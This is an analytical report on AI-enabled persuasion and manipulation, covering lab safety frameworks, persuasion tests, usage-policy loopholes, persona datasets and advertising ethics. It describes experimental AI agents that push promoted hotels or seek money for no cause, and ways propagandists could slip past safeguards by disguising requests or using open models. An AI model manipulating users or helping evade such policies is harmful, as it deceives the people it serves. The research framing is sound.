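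Allen estimated that the vaccine stories on Facebook affected roughly 3 million people. If one in a thousand of them died as a result, the toll would be about 3,000, so persuasion could plausibly cause harm on the required scale. But it seems to fail the criteria of novelty and speed, because the stories did their damage without AI and health agencies had time to answer them. A predictor does make one step much cheaper, since it can replace a survey costing tens of thousands of dollars. That would count as new only if choosing the wording were the main obstacle for propagandists, and the evidence suggests that reaching an audience is usually harder.

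Legal requirements soon led OpenAI to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It also sets a far lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion.

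OpenAI's new framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The new framework lists manipulation as a risk because regulators asked for it. The company's own older framework, which OpenAI says remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, does not list it.

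### Testing a model before release

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The addition drew on the company's earlier research into how AI manipulates people, including work by El-Sayed and colleagues.

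Google DeepMind uses human participants to test how well models can manipulate people. In research it published in March 2026, about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India took part in experiments on public policy, finance and health. The researchers separately measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and choices changed. The frequency of the techniques did not reliably predict the size of the change, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

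Testing persuasion on a model instead of on people can also mislead. In MakeMePay, one of OpenAI's older tests, a model tries to talk a target into handing over money. When the target was GPT-4o, the persuader succeeded up to 57% of the time. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test for people. Of the 34 participants who had received no special training, 11 (32%) agreed to pay, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 49%. The persuading models also differed between the two tests, and the participants knew that no real money would change hands. Even so, the result supports OpenAI's doubts about automated tests of persuasion, though it is a better reason to test on people than to skip testing.

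OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because a customer's activity might reveal that they are running a hundred fake accounts, which no test could show in advance. Monitoring is much less effective against people who use models to predict which campaigns will persuade. Their requests look like ordinary survey research, and developers can't monitor models that people have downloaded.

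Google DeepMind's experiments measure how well a model persuades people who interact with it, but not how well it ranks posts that somebody else wrote. A simple test before release would fill part of this gap. The developer could have a new model rank anti-vaccine posts whose effects researchers have already measured, then calculate the correlation (r) between the model's ranking and those effects.

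### Usage policies and the unnamed request

AI developers use usage policies to restrict what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit deceit, manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. They also prohibit classifying individuals by their behavior or personal traits. That rule could stop a shoe company from sorting its customers by personality, but it doesn't seem to cover a simulated audience of imaginary people.

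OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains what the ban on campaigning covers. A political party may not use ChatGPT to write ads for mass distribution or tailor them to groups of voters, even if the ads are truthful and a person reviews every one. It also may not ask ChatGPT which voter or audience should receive which message. It may use ChatGPT to summarize polls, analyze data and brainstorm slogans for a person to deliver.

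The page doesn't mention asking which of 20 ads written by people would persuade the average voter. A party could reasonably argue that this counts as data analysis, because the request doesn't create or distribute a message or target anyone. OpenAI's rules therefore leave unclear whether a party may use a predictor to find a strong message for everyone, though they clearly prohibit using one to match messages to voters. In most of the experiments on political messages, finding a strong message for everyone mattered more than matching.

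An earlier Anthropic policy barred customers from soliciting votes or lobbying officials. *Usage policy update* (2025) announced narrower restrictions, which took effect that September. The revised policy no longer rules out all campaign work, but it prohibits personalized campaign targeting based on individual profiles, deceptive political content and fake movements. Anthropic says in its account of its election safeguards that it uses automated classifiers to look for violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse.

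Google and Meta have focused on preventing deceptive uses of their AI. Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices when they are intended to deceive. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models prohibits creating or promoting disinformation. In 2023 Meta also barred political advertisers from using its AI tools for making ads, but still let them use its ad auction, which predicts who will click.

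None of these rules explicitly mentions ranking or pretesting messages, although all of them prohibit a propagandist's purpose in general terms. None of the four companies has made the second-order guardrails that Ashokkumar and colleagues proposed in 2024 part of its written policy. OpenAI's current policy does mention rankings, in a new rule against using its models' outputs to train competing models. Customers may not supply labels, scores or rankings for that purpose. The rule protects OpenAI's business and its safeguards, and would probably not cover a small predictor that only scores shoe ads.

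The policy also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher may need permission to check whether ChatGPT will rank anti-vaccine posts. But it allows customers to use the models for research and benchmarking. OpenAI could clarify that outsiders may test this ability on posts that are already public.

### Releasing part of a simulated population

Researchers can limit misuse by controlling what they publish. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records for testing products on simulated users. Each record can cover up to 1,290 traits, from age and income to risk tolerance. The researchers published about 1 million of the records, along with a list of uses they do not support. These include impersonating a named person, building profiles to target individuals, and "scripting persuasion" aimed at a protected group.

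This is more specific than most warnings in research on simulated audiences, such as the one from Ye and colleagues. But the wording leaves a large gap, because a propagandist who uses the personas to find the vaccine rumor that most frightens the general public is not targeting a protected group. The list also only states what the researchers support, and gives them no way to find out who has ignored it.

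Publishing only a million records, about 0.01% of the collection, doesn't limit misuse much, because a test needs far fewer. Li and colleagues used about 1,000 personas per model in most of their experiments. The published set may be more useful to a propagandist than the full collection, because it was meant to be a cleaner sample for research, with contradictions and duplicates removed.

Other people could also rebuild most of the dataset. Of the 599,847 published records based on real people, all but 355 come from existing sources such as Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and surveys. The statistics behind the other 400,000 records, which are synthetic, are largely public. Ye and colleagues' system makes rebuilding even cheaper. They spent nearly $2,000 extracting findings from published studies, and each new population now costs less than 50 cents to create. They plan to release the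 code and a public demonstration.

The choice of model may affect the results more than the personas do. When Li and colleagues showed the same personas a product page, the share choosing a paid plan ranged from 23% to 94% depending on which of three models played them. Across 88 questions, the models typically agreed with each other no more than they would by chance. Marketers should therefore be wary of any single model's forecast, and limiting the personas would not remove the effect of the model.

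Withholding data works better when the data are expensive to collect again. Repeating the campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed would cost more than $1.25 million at $2.50 per respondent, excluding the cost of making the ads. Meta's and JD.com's click records are even harder to replace, because nobody else can show ads to the same users. Models can learn from people's actual reactions in these records, whereas personas provide only estimates. The PersuasionBench team's plan to release its data in stages offered less protection, because other people may already have archives of the tweets.

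### Advertising codes and AI labels

Advertisers have regulated themselves for much longer than AI developers have. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organization, first published its marketing code in 1937 and issued the eleventh edition in 2024. The code requires marketing to be legal, decent, honest and truthful. Companies must be able to support their claims, and must not exploit consumers' inexperience or play on fear without good reason. The eleventh edition also covers marketing made with AI, for which companies remain responsible.

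National bodies apply similar codes and can ask a company to withdraw an ad. Publishers may refuse to run it, and the bad publicity can hurt the company's brand. These penalties are unlikely to deter a propagandist with no brand to protect. Political persuasion may not be covered at all. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, does not apply its code to ads whose main purpose is to influence voters.

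Newer guidance deals with disclosure. In 2023 two British trade bodies, ISBA and the IPA, advised advertisers to be open about AI when it features prominently in an ad and consumers are unlikely to notice. In 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade group, similarly asked for disclosure when AI could mislead people about whether something is authentic or who it shows. A narrower rule is sensible because people would learn to ignore labels if every retouched background had one. Like the state laws on election ads, the guidance covers how a company makes an ad but not how it chooses which ad to run.

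Developers can automatically attach information about an image's origin. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes invisible watermarks and signed metadata for images made with the company's tools, and a public site for checking them. OpenAI also renders requested pictures of election interference as cartoons, so that fewer people mistake them for evidence. However, Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not reliably reduce its influence.

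### The TARES test applied to a shoe ad

A company can judge an ad by more than whether it breaks a rule. In 2001 the communication scholars Sherry Baker and David Martinson proposed the TARES test, named after its five principles: truthfulness, authenticity, respect, equity and social responsibility. Suppose the shoe company's top-scoring draft shows an X-ray of a worn knee next to a doctor's words, "I tell my patients to run in these." The doctor is real and did say this, but the company paid for the quotation, and its only evidence is a laboratory test in which the shoe softened the impact of landing.

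The ad fails on truthfulness because the X-ray implies that the shoe prevents knee damage, which nobody has tested. Truthfulness covers the overall impression as well as the literal words. Authenticity concerns the persuader's sincerity. A marketer who wouldn't recommend the shoe to a friend with bad knees should not publish the ad. Hiding the payment makes the doctor seem more independent than they are.

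Respect means treating buyers as people who can reason about a purchase, but the X-ray is there mainly to frighten them. Equity concerns whether the audience can judge the claim on fair terms. Most runners can't tell a softer landing from a lower risk of injury, and showing the ad only to people who have searched for "knee pain" would worsen the imbalance. Social responsibility covers effects beyond the sale, such as runners buying shoes instead of getting an injury treated.

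A better version would drop the X-ray, report the laboratory result and mention the payment. The predictor may well score it lower, and a marketer who has seen both scores will be tempted to use the original. It is therefore safer to apply the test before scoring the drafts. If 12 of the 20 drafts pass and are as persuasive on average as the rest, m falls from 1.87 to 1.63, and the company loses about 13% of the expected gain.

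The test has no set standard for passing, and two honest marketers could disagree about whether an X-ray is disrespectful. It is most useful for making someone examine why a draft might have won, since best-of-N selection gives them no other reason to do so.

### When people rated AI persuaders

Fan and colleagues used TARES differently, by asking the audience to rate the persuader. In December 2025 they randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video on the history of AI or complete a tutorial that had them play a language model in training. Each participant then talked with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no stated cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting "featured" options. Participants then rated the agent from 1 to 7.

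People who rated the agent as more truthful, authentic or respectful were more likely to have been persuaded. So were people with a better opinion of AI persuasion in general, which was the measure of social responsibility. Equity ratings had no significant link to persuasion. People who reported more autonomy, which was not part of TARES, were less likely to have been persuaded.

These ratings do not establish that truthful agents persuade more people, or that giving people autonomy makes them resist. Participants rated the agent after deciding whether to donate, so those who had just donated had a reason to see it as honest. People who generally trust others may both donate more and give higher ratings. Fan and colleagues adjusted for several background differences, including trust in AI, but they did not randomly assign people to more and less truthful versions of the same agent, which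 a causal claim would require.

The questions are also a problem. The autonomy question was whether the decision reflected the participant's own judgment "rather than" the agent's influence. People who turned the agent down will naturally say yes, so the answer partly restates the outcome. The truthfulness question was whether people felt they had enough information to make an informed decision, and a confident lie can make them feel that they did.

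The hotel results are a reason not to treat the correlation as causal. People who had completed the tutorial rated the agent as more truthful on average than those who had watched the video (6.17 compared with 5.31), but fewer of them chose a promoted hotel (45% compared with 60%). The difference in hotel choices could be due to chance, and the tutorial may have affected choices in other ways, but there was no sign that persuasion rose with perceived truthfulness.

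Audience ratings are also a poor way to identify a manipulative persuader. The agent that asked for money without a cause averaged 4.89 on the TARES scale, below the charity's 5.58 but above the neutral point of 4. A predictor trained on such ratings would learn what makes an ad seem ethical, which would be just as useful to a fraudster.

### Rules a propagandist can ignore

The shoe company has contracts, customers and a reputation to protect, so it has reason to follow even loosely enforced rules. Safeguards constrain a propagandist only if they block access to something the propagandist needs.

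| Safeguard | What it restrains | Shoe company | Propagandist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by a hosted model | Model | Rarely affected | Has to disguise requests or switch models |
| Usage policies and account bans | User | Bound, with a valuable account to lose | Has to hide the purpose or use an open model |
| Lists of unsupported uses | Data | Likely to comply | Unaffected |
| Keeping reaction data private | Data | Blocked, unless it owns the data | Blocked, without a leak or costly new data |
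| Advertising codes and AI labels | Message | Bound through publishers and its reputation | Unaffected |
| TARES test | Message | Bound if it chooses to be | Unaffected |

Advertising codes, AI labels, lists of unsupported uses and the TARES test can therefore constrain marketers but not propagandists. They are still worth having, because ordinary companies send many more persuasive messages than propagandists do, and a false health claim from a shoe company can also hurt people. Usage policies have some effect on propagandists. One who is caught can open another account, but has to start again and may lose the work stored in the old one.

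The tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested trains the audience, so it doesn't require the sender's cooperation. It took about 15 minutes, and 48% of the people who completed it did what the agent wanted, compared with 59% of those who watched the video. The difference is barely statistically significant, and nobody has tested whether the effect lasts. Acceptance was lower for all three agents, including the one raising money for children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a drawback and suggest that future training should help people distinguish malicious persuasion from persuasion that benefits them.
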